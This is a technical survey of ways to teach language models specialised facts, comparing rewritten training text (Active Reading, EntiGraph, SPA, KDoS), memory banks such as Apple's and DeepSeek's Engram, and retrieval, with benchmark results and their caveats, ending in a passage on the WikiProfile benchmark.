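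Other results suggest that the larger model's involvement is not harmful in itself. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) reports that training Llama-3 models on their own answers to product questions reduced hallucination about as much as training them on answers from the more capable GPT-4o. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025), small models learned from a larger model's probabilities for all possible next words instead of from a single correct word. They mostly stayed closer to their source documents than models with ordinary fine-tuning, although one of them did slightly worse on one measure of factual accuracy. However, staying close to a supplied document is a different task from answering closed-book.

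## Teaching an 8-billion-parameter model a corpus by rewriting it

A model can memorise a document word for word and still fail to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in 2023 with biographies of 100,000 invented people. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, came from Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. Each biography had six sentences in a fixed order and gave the person's full name only once, at the start.

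They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as which company Anya worked for. They tested the models on the same kinds of questions about the other half. The models had been trained on these people's biographies but not on any questions about them.

### One wording or several

The models could continue the biographies almost perfectly, but after fine-tuning they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Repetition did not help. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes over the biographies, whichever fine-tuning settings the researchers tried. Varying the text made a large difference:

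| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled five ways | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read a person's employer from the model's internal vectors at different points in the biography. When each biography had only one wording, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until the position just before the employer's name, where it was right almost every time. The model had tied the employer to the preceding text, such as a birth date and a university, rather than to Anya, and a question that gives only her name doesn't include that text. The model did better on birth dates, which came straight after the name, and got 33% of them right.

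With five shuffled wordings, the classifier was almost always right at the first position tested, before the biography had mentioned any of the six attributes. No attribute reliably came before the employer, so only the name was useful for predicting it.

Companies may not need to rewrite everything. When some people had several biographies, the model also became better at answering questions about people who had only one. Including the practice questions with the biographies from the start, instead of in later fine-tuning, also helped. A model trained this way got 86.6% right with a single wording per person.

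### Study notes for a pump manual

Paraphrasing is only one way to vary a text. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, let the model propose its own ways of studying each document. Suppose a manual for an invented pump contains this paragraph:

> The Norvik P4 pump runs at up to 6 bar. In 2021 it replaced the P3, which ran at up to 4 bar. The P4 needs a new seal every 2,000 hours.

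Active Reading would turn it into training text as follows:

1. A prompt shows the model the paragraph and asks for strategies, specific to this document, for learning and remembering everything in it. The model might suggest comparing the two pumps, drawing up a timeline and working through a maintenance problem.
2. Another prompt asks the model to apply one of these strategies to the paragraph. The comparison might state that the P4 can run at 2 bar more than the P3. The maintenance problem might ask when a P4 that got a new seal at 5,000 hours needs the next one, and answer that it is due at 7,000.
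3. The researchers repeat this with other strategies and train the model on the results.

Another version is for when the type of test is known. For example, its prompt tells the model to prepare for a trivia competition, so the model first writes questions covering the document and then a study strategy for each one.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, using the Wikipedia articles behind SimpleWikiQA, a set of 3,449 questions about obscure facts, and the company filings behind FinanceBench, a test of financial questions. Some FinanceBench questions require only finding a fact, while others require calculation or reasoning. For each rewriting method, they generated about 4 billion words and trained the model for up to 20,000 steps, with 10% general text mixed in. GPT-4o graded the answers.

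| Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding facts | FinanceBench, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, for a known test | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |
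| No further training, right document supplied | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

On SimpleWikiQA, the trained model did as well from memory as the original model did when given the right article. The original model is a weak baseline because it had not been trained to answer questions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which had, scored 90.6% with the same articles. On FinanceBench, even the original 8B model did much better with the document than any version did from memory.

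Active Reading worked better than synthetic questions and answers, even though it produced the needed fact slightly less often for a sample of 100 questions. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, since the texts Active Reading produced from the same article shared fewer phrases. Paraphrasing soon stopped helping as they generated more text, while Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words. Generating the text with a larger model did not help. The 8B model scored 66.3% after training on its own text and 62.3% after training on text from a 70B model.

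The model wrote more than half a million words of notes on each of the roughly 6,000 articles, which make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia.

### More documents, worse recall

Most companies have far more than 6,000 documents. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training set, accuracy on the original SimpleWikiQA questions fell substantially. Even the larger set covered less than 2% of Wikipedia.

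Limited storage capacity is an unlikely cause. If each article held 100 facts of 30 bits each, a collection 16 times the size of the original would contain about 290 million bits, less than 2% of what eight billion parameters could hold at 2 bits per parameter.

Two changes to the training restored recall. The researchers raised the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0003 because they suspected that small updates kept the model too close to its starting point to learn many new facts. Large updates damaged what the model already knew, so the researchers also added much more general text.

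They tested mixtures in which notes on the SimpleWikiQA articles made up from 80% down to 2.5% of the training text. The rest was half general text and half notes on other Wikipedia articles. Every run included 5,000 steps' worth of training on the SimpleWikiQA notes, so the total rose from 6,250 steps at 80% to 200,000 at 2.5%. Some of the mixtures with less general text did badly. But at 2.5%, accuracy on SimpleWikiQA was back to its original level, with no extra training on those articles.

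The amount of general text, the number of other articles and the total length of training all rose together, so this result does not show that general text alone was responsible. The successful run used 32 times as much training text as the shortest one. The result also seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that models do not learn facts that fall below a certain share of the training text. But that threshold falls as models grow, and they measured it on models with at most a few hundred million parameters.

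When Lin and colleagues asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the model trained on the 40% mixture answered "geoffrey hinton". Hinton won the award in a different year, and the article named him. The model had learned something about the award and its winners, but not which winner belonged to which year. A user would find this kind of hallucination hard to spot.

### A trillion tokens about Wikipedia

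The researchers then applied the method to all six million articles. They generated a trillion tokens of notes, added a trillion tokens of general text and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the mixture four times. They tested the resulting model, WikiExpert, on SimpleQA, the larger test from which they had taken the SimpleWikiQA questions. It answered 23.5% of the questions correctly, up from 7.3%. Llama 3.1 405B, with about 50 times as many parameters, scored 17.1%. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which covers more common facts, rose less, from 64.3% to 68.5%.

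WikiExpert still recalled far less than the model that had studied only the relevant articles. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, and WikiExpert answered about 1,017 correctly. Even if all of those were among the 3,449 SimpleWikiQA questions, it would score 29% on that part, less than half the specialised model's score. Some of the gap may be because WikiExpert trained on fewer tokens of notes per article, about 670,000 compared with up to roughly 1.6 million for the specialised model.

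Although half of the training text was general, accuracy also fell from 54.4% to 48.6% on school mathematics problems and from 48.0% to 39.4% on short programming tasks. Scores on most other tests changed by less than two points.

### Writing about pairs of things

An older method, EntiGraph, generates varied text by combining items from a document. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a model that first lists the people, places and concepts in the document. The model then receives two or three of them at a time and explains how they relate to each other in that document. Twenty items give 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so even a short document can produce a lot of different text.

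Yang's corpus was QuALITY, a set of 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens, with four-option multiple-choice questions about them. GPT-4 Turbo expanded it to 455 million tokens using EntiGraph. Training on the expanded text raised Llama 3 8B's closed-book accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%, while training on the original texts lowered it below 39.5%. Giving the model retrieved passages without either kind of training resulted in 60.4% accuracy, and combining retrieval with EntiGraph training resulted in 62.6%.

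Yang uses a simplified learner to explain how a model can learn more from a text that adds no information. The learner stores only the links stated in its training text, so if one passage links A to B and another links B to C, it does not store a link from A to C. EntiGraph picks two items at random and, if a chain of stated links connects them, writes out the direct links from the first item to all the others in the chain. Most of these links are new at first, but later ones increasingly repeat what the text already contains. Accuracy should therefore rise in proportion to the amount of text, then with its logarithm, and finally level off. In the experiment, accuracy was still rising with the logarithm at 455 million tokens, so each doubling of the text added about the same number of points.

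GPT-4 Turbo could have added its own knowledge to the rewritten text. To test this, Yang replaced it with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about as capable as the model being trained. Accuracy was lower than with the same amount of text from GPT-4 Turbo, but it rose at the same rate and, at 334 million tokens, exceeded GPT-4 Turbo's closed-book score of 51.3%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the rewriting rather than from GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge.

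### Seven fixed prompts

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, question whether rewriting needs several stages. Their method uses the same seven prompts for every document. They ask for an explanation of key concepts, a mind map, a list of implications, questions that require analysis, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. The researchers compared this method with earlier ones using the same number of training tokens:

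| Training text | SQuAD (120 million tokens) | QuALITY (455 million) | MultiHop-RAG (15 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 39.3% | 73.2% |
| Paraphrases | 86.9% | – | – |
| Questions and answers | 89.6% | 52.3% | – |
| SEAL | 74.2% | – | – |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.2% | 84.3% |
| Active Reading, general | 90.3% | 51.8% | 84.4% |
| SPA | 91.3% | 57.0% | 88.4% |

SQuAD and QuALITY test knowledge of single passages or books, while MultiHop-RAG questions require combining information from several news articles. The model was Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD and Llama 3 8B on the other two.

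SPA scored highest on all three benchmarks, but some of the differences are tiny. On SQuAD it beat Active Reading by about ten questions out of 974. On QuALITY it beat EntiGraph by less than a point, but EntiGraph's texts were generated by GPT-4 Turbo and SPA's by gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper open model from OpenAI. In a smaller test with 27 million tokens, using gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4 Turbo to generate questions and answers lowered accuracy from 53.0% to 47.5%. This drop is larger than most of the differences between methods, so SPA might have beaten EntiGraph by more if the same model had generated both sets of texts. SPA's advantage over Active Reading on QuALITY is more convincing because both methods used gpt-oss-120b.

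Paraphrasing did almost as well as the elaborate methods in Tang and colleagues' experiment on SQuAD, but far worse in Lin and colleagues' experiment. The size of the collection probably explains much of the difference. Tang and colleagues used only 200 passages of about 150 tokens and generated some 600,000 tokens about each. A company that tests a rewriting method on a few pages could easily conclude that simple paraphrases are enough, even if they would work poorly on its full collection.

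SEAL uses reinforcement learning to train the writer, rewarding it when a model trained on its text answers questions well. SEAL did better than SPA with very little text but stopped improving early. Its texts had become so repetitive that a standard program compressed them to about a nineteenth of their size, compared with about a quarter for SPA's.

### How widely the facts are spread

Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis*, kept the amount of text fixed and varied how similar the facts in it were. Their method, KDoS, starts with 14 million questions and answers based on Wikipedia. It groups similar questions, combines the facts behind them into new questions, and then decides which of these to keep. To guide the choice, it represents each question's facts as a vector and computes a density,

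ρ = T / V

where T is the number of tokens and V is the volume of a sphere whose radius is the average distance of the vectors from their centre. If the density is too high, the method favours questions far from the centre. If it is too low, it favours questions close to it.

In the experiments, models learned best at densities between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁴, and much worse above about 10¹² to 10²⁸, depending on the model and the amount of data. The ranges are this wide because volume changes very quickly with radius when vectors have hundreds of dimensions. With 384 dimensions, as here, a density 10⁴⁰ times as high corresponds to a radius only about a fifth smaller. The numbers also depend on the choice of vectors, so another company could not simply copy them.

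Qwen3-4B answered 16.1% of questions correctly across six tests before training and 22.8% after KDoS training. With the same number of training tokens, it scored 18.3% when the synthetic questions were chosen at random, 20.9% when they were divided equally among subjects and 21.5% when difficult ones were favored. KDoS therefore beat random selection by 4.5 percentage points, but each of the two simpler methods achieved more than half of that gain. On SimpleQA, the score rose only from 3.5% to 8.0%.

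### Rewarding answers that use the documents

Nie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Domain Knowledge for Large Language Models*, changed the training procedure and left the documents as they were. Their method, reinforcement learning from augmented generation, has the model answer each multiple-choice training question twice, once with relevant passages and once without. It treats the answer given with the passages as the better one. Training then increases

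σ(r_w − r_l − γ)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and γ is a fixed margin. The reward r_w is higher when the model gives more probability to the passages themselves and to the answer based on them. The other reward, r_l, is higher when the model gives more probability to the answer it chose without the passages. Training therefore strengthens the first two and weakens the third. If both answers are the same, the model trains only on the passages. Limits on the rewards for the two answers stop training from pushing the probabilities of those answers too far, but the reward for the passages has no such limit.

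The largest gain was on questions about events after the model's original training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.9% with this method, 35.8% with the usual two-stage training (continued pretraining, then fine-tuning), and 30.2% with no further training. On US medical licensing questions, it scored 34.8% with this method and 33.3% with two-stage training. On law questions, it scored 41.9% with this method and 39.3% with no further training, a difference of only three answers out of 117.

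These comparisons did not use equal processor time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method needed 34 hours on the medical task, compared with 10 for the two-stage training, and 8 hours compared with 1 on current events. On law it needed less time, 9 hours compared with 28. Nie and colleagues also did not compare it with any rewriting method. Continued pretraining on the original text did not improve the score on current events, as Allen-Zhu and Li's results would suggest, so rewriting the text might have achieved some of the same improvement.

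Rewriting methods that use the same number of training tokens can also differ in how much money and computing they need to generate the text. Tang and colleagues put the price of gpt-oss-120b at about a fiftieth of GPT-4 Turbo's. Li and colleagues used 1,024 processors to generate and filter their questions and 64 for the training experiments.

### False statements in the rewritten text

A model that rewrites a manual can also introduce false or unsupported claims. In the pump example, it might add that the P3 is no longer on sale, which the paragraph does not mention. That claim would then become a training example like any other, possibly in several versions.

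The prompts differ in how well they guard against this. Several of Tang and colleagues' prompts forbid facts that are not in the text. Lin and colleagues' prompt for paraphrases forbids adding material, but their prompt for applying an Active Reading strategy does not. Lin and colleagues measured how often the notes contained the right answers but give no rate for false statements.

Yang's team read 150 sentences of EntiGraph's output and classed about half as subjective, such as interpretations of a story. The source supported 94.4% of the rest. This is a good rate, but the sample contained only about 70 factual sentences, so the true figure could be between 89% and 99%. Even at 94.4%, a corpus of 455 million tokens would contain almost half a million unsupported sentences, assuming 25 tokens per sentence. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the sample, and a small model writing its own training text might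 make more mistakes.

KDoS carries a greater risk because the writing model adds related facts from its own memory. In one run, two judge models found defects in 834,624 of 2,161,357 new questions, or 39%. Most of the defects were faulty questions or wrong answers. The method normally discards defective items, but some errors may remain because the judges are also language models and, when checking facts, are instructed to reject an answer only if they are certain it is wrong.

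Leaving out this filter lowered average accuracy by about one point, from 22.8% to 21.7%. This small drop should not reassure a company that needs reliable answers, because users may come across wrong answers about obscure subjects that the test does not cover.

### Higher accuracy and false answers

Nearly all the results for these methods are percentages of correct answers. These scores don't separate wrong answers from refusals, so they cannot show whether a model hallucinates less. Li and colleagues' judge sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, but their main results report only the correct ones. The multiple-choice tests used by Yang and by Nie and colleagues score only which option a model picks, so they don't measure whether it would decline to answer if given the option.

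WikiExpert failed to answer 76.5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 92.7% for the original model. These figures include both refusals and false answers. If the original had declined half of all the questions and WikiExpert had declined none, false answers would have risen from 42.7% to 76.5% while accuracy tripled. These refusal rates are hypothetical, but Pletenev and colleagues saw a model stop declining questions after it learned only ten new facts. On SimpleWikiQA, the specialised model improved so much that false answers probably fell, unless the original model declined more than about 60% of the questions.

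Two experiments measured false statements more directly. In one, Yang asked trained models to summarise QuALITY articles from memory and used GPT-4 to count true and false claims. When asked for longer summaries, the model trained on the original articles added many false claims and hardly any important true ones. The EntiGraph model added important true claims and only a few false ones, about as many as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is better evidence than any of the accuracy scores that rewriting can reduce hallucination, though it covers only one kind of task.

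Nie and colleagues asked models to explain their correct answers, and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the explanations were clear and factually accurate. Before further training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 27.6% of the medical questions correctly and 26.2% both correctly and with a good explanation. Continued pretraining and fine-tuning raised correct answers to 33.3% of questions but lowered correct answers with good explanations to 25.0%. Adding reinforcement learning raised these to 34.8% and 32.4%.

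One variant of the method replaced the model's own document-based answers with the official ones. The model still answered 31.0% of the medical questions correctly, more than before training, but it lost most of its ability to explain why the answers were right and could do so properly for only 4.2% of the questions. The same change did much less harm on law and astronomy.

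## Facts kept outside the core model in memory banks and retrieved documents

Rewriting documents helps a model store rare facts, but it puts them in weights that the model uses for every word it writes. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* that rare facts should be kept out of those weights. For example, a phone assistant rarely needs Albert Einstein's exact date of birth, but if a small model has memorised it, the weights that hold it take up scarce fast memory and are used in every calculation.

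Training on unrelated text can also overwrite a rare fact stored in shared weights before the fact appears again. If rare facts had their own weights, training on most other text would not change those weights. The small model could then reserve its ordinary weights for language, reasoning and common knowledge.

### Apple's memory bank

Pouransari and colleagues, who work at Apple, attach a large bank of memory parameters to a small core model and use only a tiny part of the bank at a time. Lamini's memory experts follow a similar plan, but the Apple team also tested whether the answers were right. Their system works as follows:

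1. A separate program turns 3.2 billion web documents into vectors and sorts them into 16 groups of similar documents. It splits each group into 16, and each of those into 16 again, which gives 4,096 groups at the third level.
2. Each group at each level gets its own block of parameters.
3. When a question arrives, the program finds the closest of the 16 largest groups, then the closest group inside that one, then the closest inside that.
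4. The system attaches the three matching blocks to the core model, which then answers.

The blocks widen the model's feed-forward layers, so each one supplies extra keys and values for a particular kind of text. For the 160-million-parameter model, a block has 13.8 million parameters at the first level, 3.4 million at the second and 0.86 million at the third. The model fetches 18 million parameters for each question, and the whole bank contains

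16 × 13.8 + 256 × 3.4 + 4,096 × 0.86 ≈ 4,600 million parameters.

The system learns by ordinary next-word prediction, and nobody has to mark facts as rare. Each document changes only the core model and the document's own three blocks. The core model learns from all the text, while a third-level block learns from only about one text in 4,096. Suppose a fact makes up a billionth of the training text and always appears in the same group. It then makes up about one part in 244,000 of the text that reaches its block, so it has much less competition there.

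This protects a fact from unrelated text but not from similar text, which shares its block. Kaplan and colleagues found that similar names cause the most interference, so some of the risk probably remains.

### Results for three core models

The team first trained each core model alone on 1.1 trillion tokens, then trained it together with its memory bank on another 1.1 trillion. As a control, they trained a fixed block as large as the fetched blocks but the same for every question.

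| Core model | Test | No memory | Fixed block | Fetched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | Seven knowledge tests | 34.1% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 160 million | TriviaQA | 9.3% | 12.1% | 17.3% |
| 410 million | Seven knowledge tests | 40.9% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 410 million | TriviaQA | 17.2% | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| 1.4 billion | Seven knowledge tests | 49.7% | 51.3% | 54.9% |
| 1.4 billion | TriviaQA | 35.1% | 38.9% | 45.2% |

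The fixed block is the fairer comparison, because the models without memory had only half as much training. Fetching blocks to suit the question added about 4 points to the average of the seven tests, and 5 to 9 points on TriviaQA, one of the seven. It added less than one point on six other tests, which depend more on language and common knowledge. This pattern is consistent with the bank mostly holding specialised facts.

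A test on the chemical elements shows the effect on rare facts more directly. The models completed the sentence "The atomic number of ... is" for all 118 elements, which the researchers sorted by how often each name appears in the training data. On the rarest fifth, about 24 elements, the 1.4-billion-parameter model got 17% right without memory and 83% with it. When the researchers blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the memory bank, the 410-million-parameter model's score on all elements fell from 70% to 20%.

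The elements suit this method well. The prompt names the element, so the right block is easy to find, and even an obscure element probably has more written about it than most companies' products.

A bank can also be added to an existing model without changing the model's weights. Adding one raised Gemma 3 270M's score on atomic numbers from 1.7% to 49.2%, and Qwen2.5-0.5B's from 53.4% to 90.4%. But these banks were also trained on 1.1 trillion tokens of web text, so the results don't show how well a bank would learn a few thousand manuals.

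### What the bank costs

The memory banks for the three core models take up 9, 25 and 42 gigabytes, while the core models take up about 0.3, 0.8 and 2.9 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

This is an inefficient use of storage. The 160-million-parameter model and its bank together have almost 4.8 billion parameters, but they score slightly lower on the seven tests than an ordinary 410-million-parameter model. Enlarging the bank is also an inefficient way to raise the score. When the researchers added a fourth level, making the bank four times as large, and trained it for twice as long, the score rose by only about one point.

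The design suits devices with plenty of storage but little fast memory, such as phones. The blocks needed for a question add only about a tenth to the model's size, and the rest of the bank can stay on a slower disk. On a data-centre processor, with the bank in the computer's main memory, the 1.4-billion-parameter model took 1,070 milliseconds to write 40 tokens, versus 1,017 without the bank. The team's figures for loading blocks on a device are based on hypothetical hardware.

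The system can also fetch the wrong block. With the right blocks, the 1.4-billion-parameter model correctly gave fermium's atomic number as 100 and named one of its discoverers. With the wrong third-level block, it still answered 100 but added a wrong atomic weight. With all three blocks wrong, it answered 92, the number for uranium, with no sign in the wording that this was wrong.

In a larger test on school science questions, a 160-million-parameter model scored 55.5% without memory and 60.9% with the right block. It averaged 55.8% across the right block and 15 neighbouring ones. On average, a neighbouring block therefore gives about the same accuracy as no memory, at least on multiple-choice questions.

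### Looking up short phrases

DeepSeek's Engram chooses what to fetch by the last few tokens instead of the general subject. As Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, a fixed formula converts the last two and the last three tokens into row numbers in large tables of learned vectors. The model adds the vectors from those rows to its own, after multiplying them by a gate

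α = σ(h·k / √d)

where h is the model's current vector, k is a key made from the retrieved vectors, and d is the length of both. The model rescales h and k before comparing them. If they don't match, α is close to zero and the retrieved vectors have little effect. This helps when two phrases happen to share a row, or when a phrase has several meanings.

The team compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feed-forward blocks and uses a few for each token. Both had 26.7 billion parameters and used 3.8 billion per token, so neither was small in total size. Engram raised accuracy from 48.8% to 50.7% on TriviaQA, but only from 19.2% to 19.4% on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. The gain was larger on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose from 50.9% to 55.9%. The researchers think the lookup means the early layers don't have to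 piece together common names, which leaves more layers for reasoning.

With its tables switched off, Engram kept only 29% of its TriviaQA performance but 81 to 93% of its reading comprehension performance. The Engram paper concludes that the tables are the model's main store of facts. However, Engram had learned to rely on its tables, and a model trained without any did almost as well on TriviaQA as the intact Engram model. The result therefore shows where Engram keeps its facts, but it doesn't show that the tables let the model hold many more.

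Engram worked best with its table in the second layer, while Apple's memory blocks worked better in later layers. The 160-million-parameter model got 2.5% of the atomic numbers right with all of Apple's memory in its first ten layers, and 20.3% with the memory in its last ten. This is probably because Engram helps the model recognise a name, while Apple's blocks supply facts about a name it has already recognised.

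A lookup table can be very large without slowing the model much, because the computer can work out in advance which rows it needs. A table with 100 billion parameters, kept in main memory, slowed an eight-billion-parameter model by 2.8% in a test that measured only speed. At 16 bits per parameter, such a table would take up 200 gigabytes.

Results for smaller models are mixed. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Engram and ordinary mixture-of-experts models with 0.92 and 2.8 billion parameters. Engram's average over nine tests was slightly lower at the smaller size (45.0% against 45.6%) and slightly higher at the larger one (52.4% against 52.0%). The lower average at the smaller size is due to a single yes-or-no test, and Engram was slightly ahead on the other eight.

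Their own method takes its memory from a larger model. They run Qwen3.5-35B-A3B once over the million most frequent sequences of two, three and four tokens and store its internal vectors, which take up about 12 gigabytes per layer. The small model looks up the longest matching sequence and uses an Engram table if there is none. This raised the averages to 47.0% and 53.9%. But the stored vectors cover only frequent phrases, and none of the nine tests is a closed-book test of obscure facts, so the results don't show whether the method works for specialised knowledge.

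### Retrieval compared with training

Facts can also stay outside the model as ordinary documents, which people can read and correct. The best-known early comparison of retrieval and training is by Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*. They used three seven-billion-parameter models, which are now old, and Wikipedia articles on five academic subjects and on recent US events. What they call fine-tuning is continued pretraining. The 910 questions about recent events had several options each, and the articles described events after the models' original training:

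| Model | No help | Retrieval | Trained on articles | Trained with paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval clearly outperformed training, and training made the models worse at using the retrieved passages. On the academic subjects, retrieval beat training in 28 of 30 comparisons. Combining the two beat retrieval alone in 8 of the 30, tied in 5 and did worse in 17.

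These results exaggerate retrieval's advantage. GPT-4 wrote each question about recent events from a single passage in the collection, so one passage always contained the answer. For the academic subjects, the reported scores are the best obtained with up to five retrieved passages, and the number of passages that worked best varied unpredictably. On one version of the chemistry test, Llama 2 scored 28% with one passage and 37% with none. The training that retrieval was compared against was also weak by current standards, with at most ten paraphrases of each passage.

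Better rewriting of the training text narrows the gap between answering from memory and answering with retrieved documents. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on up to 40 sets of rewrites of 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, in simple, encyclopaedic, difficult and question-and-answer styles. They tested it on 468 questions about the articles. Their graphs show that the trained model answered from memory about as well as the original model did when given the best-matching article, and only a few points below what the original model scored when always given the right article.

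This is less impressive because GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and the rewritten texts in the main comparison, so some practice questions may have resembled the test. Also, training without the question-and-answer style did only about as well as a weaker form of retrieval, which supplied five short extracts instead of a whole article. Finding the right article among 117 is easy. A larger collection would make retrieval harder, but Lin and colleagues found that it makes recall from memory harder too.

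Retrieval lowered scores on seven unrelated tests more than most of the training methods did, because the system put a news article before every question, whether or not it was relevant. A company could avoid much of this loss by retrieving documents only for questions about its own subject.

Pouransari and colleagues compared retrieval with their memory bank. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, adding a Wikipedia article to the prompt raised the average score on the knowledge tests from 46.9% to 49.2%, while the bank raised it to 52.4%. The Wikipedia collection is 21 gigabytes, half the size of the bank, but reading the article increased the computation per question by about 70%, compared with 10% for the bank. The retrieval system was deliberately simple, and the model had not been trained to follow instructions, so a better system might have reversed the result.

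### When retrieval finds the wrong passage

The best argument for training facts into a model that already has retrieval is that retrieval often fails. *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025) tested Mistral-7B on two IBM technical books from 2024. The retrieval system searched 4,765 passages from 34 publications and gave the model the five best matches for each question. Based on the paper's averages, none of the five came from the right document for nearly two-fifths of the questions.

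Supplying the right document does not guarantee a correct answer. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B scored low on financial questions even with the right filing.

An earlier method, RAFT, trains a model to answer correctly whether retrieval succeeds or fails. Some training questions come with a useful passage and others only with irrelevant ones. Bhushan and colleagues found that because each question appears in only one of these situations, the model learns to rely on passages for some parts of the book and on memory for others. To demonstrate this, they always supplied useful passages for two chapters during training. When retrieval later failed on those chapters, the model's answers contained 68.1% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 75.0% for a model trained with their own method.

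Their method, PA-RAG, trains a LoRA adapter and makes four changes:

- A larger model writes up to five different answers to each training question.
- Each answer is randomly paired with useful or irrelevant passages, so the model usually meets the same question in both situations.
- A short label before each question identifies the subject.
- The training data includes general questions with the model's own original answers, which reduces forgetting.

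A larger model, Mixtral-8x22B, judged the answers:

| Share judged correct | Book 1, retrieval failed | Book 1, retrieval worked | Book 2, retrieval failed | Book 2, retrieval worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, no training | 61.1% | 93.4% | 58.6% | 73.2% |
| Training, no passages | 83.8% | 84.1% | 69.4% | 70.7% |
| Same trained model, with passages | 71.9% | 86.8% | 61.7% | 68.3% |
| RAFT | 76.0% | 87.2% | 73.1% | 78.0% |
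| PA-RAG | 91.0% | 98.1% | 83.7% | 87.7% |

The third row shows that simply adding retrieval to a trained model can hurt its performance. On the first book, irrelevant passages lowered its score from 83.8% to 71.9%, so they made it miss questions it could otherwise answer from memory. Training also made the model worse at using relevant passages, since it scored lower than the untrained model on both books when retrieval worked.

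PA-RAG did best in all four columns, and a second judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave similar scores. PA-RAG also lowered the average on general tests by less than 2 points, compared with about 5 for the other training methods. Most of the improvement came from the multiple answers. Without them, the overall score on the first book fell from 95.3% to 84.9%.

The scores probably overstate how well the method would handle new questions. Mixtral generated about 5,100 questions on the first book's 76 pages, and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing, so many test questions must have been close to ones the model had trained on. A separate test on the second book, with answers of at most eight words, was harder. When retrieval failed, PA-RAG scored 75.2% and the untrained model 47.2%.

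### When both together are better than either

Training and retrieval work well together if the trained model can use retrieved passages and ignore bad ones. PA-RAG trains the model to do both. Apple's memory bank can preserve these abilities by adding facts without changing the core model too much. On the knowledge tests, the 410-million-parameter model scored 41.6% with Wikipedia articles, 44.5% with the bank and 45.7% with both. In Yang's EntiGraph experiment, combining training and retrieval also gave a small benefit. Ovadia's models were not trained with passages, and combining training and retrieval usually gave them worse results than retrieval alone.

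The facts also need to be new to the model. Bhushan and colleagues tried PA-RAG on 50 questions based on Wikipedia, which Mistral had probably already seen. The trained model got 39 right, the same as the untrained model with retrieval. When retrieval failed, it got 21 of 26 right instead of 17, but when retrieval worked, it got 18 of 24 instead of 22. The sample is small, but the trained model seems to rely too much on its memory.

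PA-RAG also trains the model to answer even when none of the passages helps. If the fact is not in the weights either, this could teach the model to guess, as Becker and colleagues' experiments suggest. Bhushan and colleagues did not measure how often it declined to answer. *Winning Big with Small Models* describes a more cautious system for questions about a Samsung television manual. Its model is trained to reply "I don't know", in a way that fits the question, when retrieval fails or the manual has no answer. This avoids some false answers, but the model may also decline questions it could have answered from memory.

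## Facts that are stored but cannot be recalled

When a model answers wrongly, an accuracy score cannot show whether it never stored the fact or stored it but could not recall it. Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark to separate these two problems and tested 13 models on it. The benchmark asks ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

### Ten questions about one fact

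One of the facts is about Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of the group Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The questions test it in different ways:

- **With the original text:** The model sees the start of the Wikipedia article, up to the words "along with bassist", and has to continue it. In a second version, a question asking for the bassist's name follows the passage.
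- **Direct questions:** Two closed-book questions ask who the bassist was. One stays close to the article's wording and the other is more conversational.
- **Reverse questions:** Two more name Paterson and ask for the band.
- **Multiple choice:** The last four repeat the closed-book questions with four options each.

The model answers each question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also one of the 13 models tested, grades the answers. The grade for a question is

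g = correct / (correct + incorrect)

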